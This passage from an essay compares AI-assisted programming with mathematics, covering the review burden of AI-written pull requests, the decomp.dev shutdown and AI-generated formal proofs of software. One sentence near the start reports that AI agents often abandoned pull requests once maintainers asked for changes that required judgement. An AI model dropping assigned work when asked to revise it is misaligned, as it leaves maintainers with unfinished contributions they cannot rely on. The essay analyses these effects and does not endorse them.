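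Maintainers could also sort contributions before reading them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. About 28 percent merged instantly, but agents often abandoned others once a maintainer asked for changes that required judgement. A simple model predicted which pull requests would take the most effort to review from details such as their size and the types of file they changed. The fifth it ranked highest included 69 percent of the pull requests that took the most effort. A project could ask for more from the contributors who submitted that fifth before anyone reviewed their work, though it would still miss almost a third of the most demanding pull requests.

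### decomp.dev

Some programmers value the work itself, as Weinreich does in mathematics. The website decomp.dev tracked projects to decompile video games. Decompiling a game means rebuilding its source code from the finished program. In "matching" decompilation, the rebuilt code has to compile into the original program, so a computer can measure progress exactly. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years.

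On 15 October 2026 the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was shutting down. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter's explanation that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". Encounter accepted that AI could greatly speed up the work with human guidance and code review, but objected to how some people used it. Some copied a group's unfinished code and had AI complete it, contributing little to the original project. Others rushed out barely working versions of a game while the volunteers were still decompiling it. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects but continued to track existing ones.

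Many people still benefit from faster decompilation. Players who try to finish games in record time use the code to look for glitches, and archivists use decompilation to recreate code that might otherwise be lost. Those who enjoyed the challenge or the company lost the most. Encounter had designed the site's progress figures to keep them motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Tracking the figures became "a hollow numbers game" once AI could raise them with little effort.

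This account comes from one administrator and doesn't include how many volunteers stopped. But it raises a problem for Tao's proposal to build large problem sets with machine-checked answers. The exact check that made decompilation satisfying for volunteers also made it easy for AI to take over. Mathematicians can use such problem sets to keep machine-made proofs away from referees, but the sets probably won't also sustain a community of human solvers.

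### Proofs in place of review

If people can't read all the code that AI writes, they could ask AI to prove that the code works. Such proofs, known as formal verification, had been too expensive for most software because they took experts years. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued for using AI to write them in *Prediction* (2025). He wrote that AI models suit the task because a proof checker rejects their mistakes, and that a checked proof would make AI-generated code preferable to handwritten code.

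Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). They began with existing "fuzz tests", small programs that feed a library random or distorted inputs to see whether any makes it crash. However long a fuzz test runs, it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

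Claude's task was to turn "we found no crash" into "there is no crash". If $P$ is the test program and $x$ is its input, the statement to prove is roughly

$$\text{for every } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } P(x) \text{ exits normally.}$$

The number of inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. Claude instead wrote proofs about the compiled program, which consists of the machine instructions that a chip executes. This avoids having to trust the compiler, which translates source code into those instructions. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего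 ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

These proofs are a good example of a machine route, because nobody has to read them. But they cover only what the tests exercise. A library that unpacked every compressed file into an empty one would never crash, so it could pass a test that didn't check the output. The proofs also assume one type of chip, a simplified model of Linux, and a program that does one thing at a time. They don't cover hardware faults or errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once.

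In November, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove more ambitious properties of the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The same month, Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, reported on using AI agents to verify parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. The table shows what people still have to take on trust in each project.

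| Software | What AI agents proved | Size of the formal code | What people must trust or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million lines | The models of the chip and Linux, and the choice of tests |
| Signal | Security properties of its encryption | 6.5 million lines | About 26,000 lines describing the chip and the intended behaviour |
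| CPython | Properties of 4,071 functions | 613,318 lines | That the Lean copy of each function matches the original |

For Signal, people have to trust only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but that still leaves 26,000 lines, which is 26 times the limit Palomar sets for the statements its readers audit. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Otherwise, a user may mistake a proof that a program never crashes for a proof that it does its job.

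### Where software differs from proofs

Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem claims before they argue about its proof, but nobody has written down exactly what most software should do. Python has a reference manual, but it leaves out many unusual cases, and in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language. The agents that Andrews and Zhang used therefore copied CPython's code line by line into Lean and tested each copy against CPython before proving anything about it. This produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash the program or corrupt its memory, though someone still had to decide which odd behaviours were bugs.

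Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the CPython project supports their argument. Keles uses a car to explain why some programming work will never be formal. A database is like the engine because engineers can specify its job, while a user interface is like the seat because it depends on taste and comfort. Machine routes in programming can therefore reach databases more easily than user interfaces. In mathematics they can in principle reach every theorem that someone has stated precisely.

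The comparison fits less well on the value of understanding. A program that no one fully understands can still do its users' accounts correctly, but much of a proof's value to mathematicians comes from reading it. Programmers therefore have less reason than mathematicians to hold back a result until someone can explain it, which may be why a company like StrongDM can forbid human review while no mathematics journal has done anything similar.

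A company can also reorganize how it reviews work, as a city can redesign its streets for cars. The chief technology officer who demanded twice the output also had authority over the reviewers, and could have hired more of them or changed what they checked. Nobody has that authority over mathematics, so referees can face a similar increase in work without anyone having chosen it.

But maintaining a program requires understanding it. A theorem stays proved even if its Lean code needs updating, whereas a program has to change when users want something new, a law changes, or someone finds a security flaw. Whoever changes it has to know which behaviour is deliberate and which is accidental. A team that merged code without reading it may not realise it lacks this knowledge until the person or agent that wrote the code is no longer available to ask.

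The evidence so far is divided. He and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated code left programmers with a weaker understanding of their own systems. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than other code. The finding that agents' changes needed no extra follow-up work supports the second result, but it covers a limited period, and maintenance problems can take years to appear.

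AI agents may also take over maintenance. People would then need to know less about how a program works, but they would still have to know what they want it to do and notice when a change violates a requirement that nobody wrote down.
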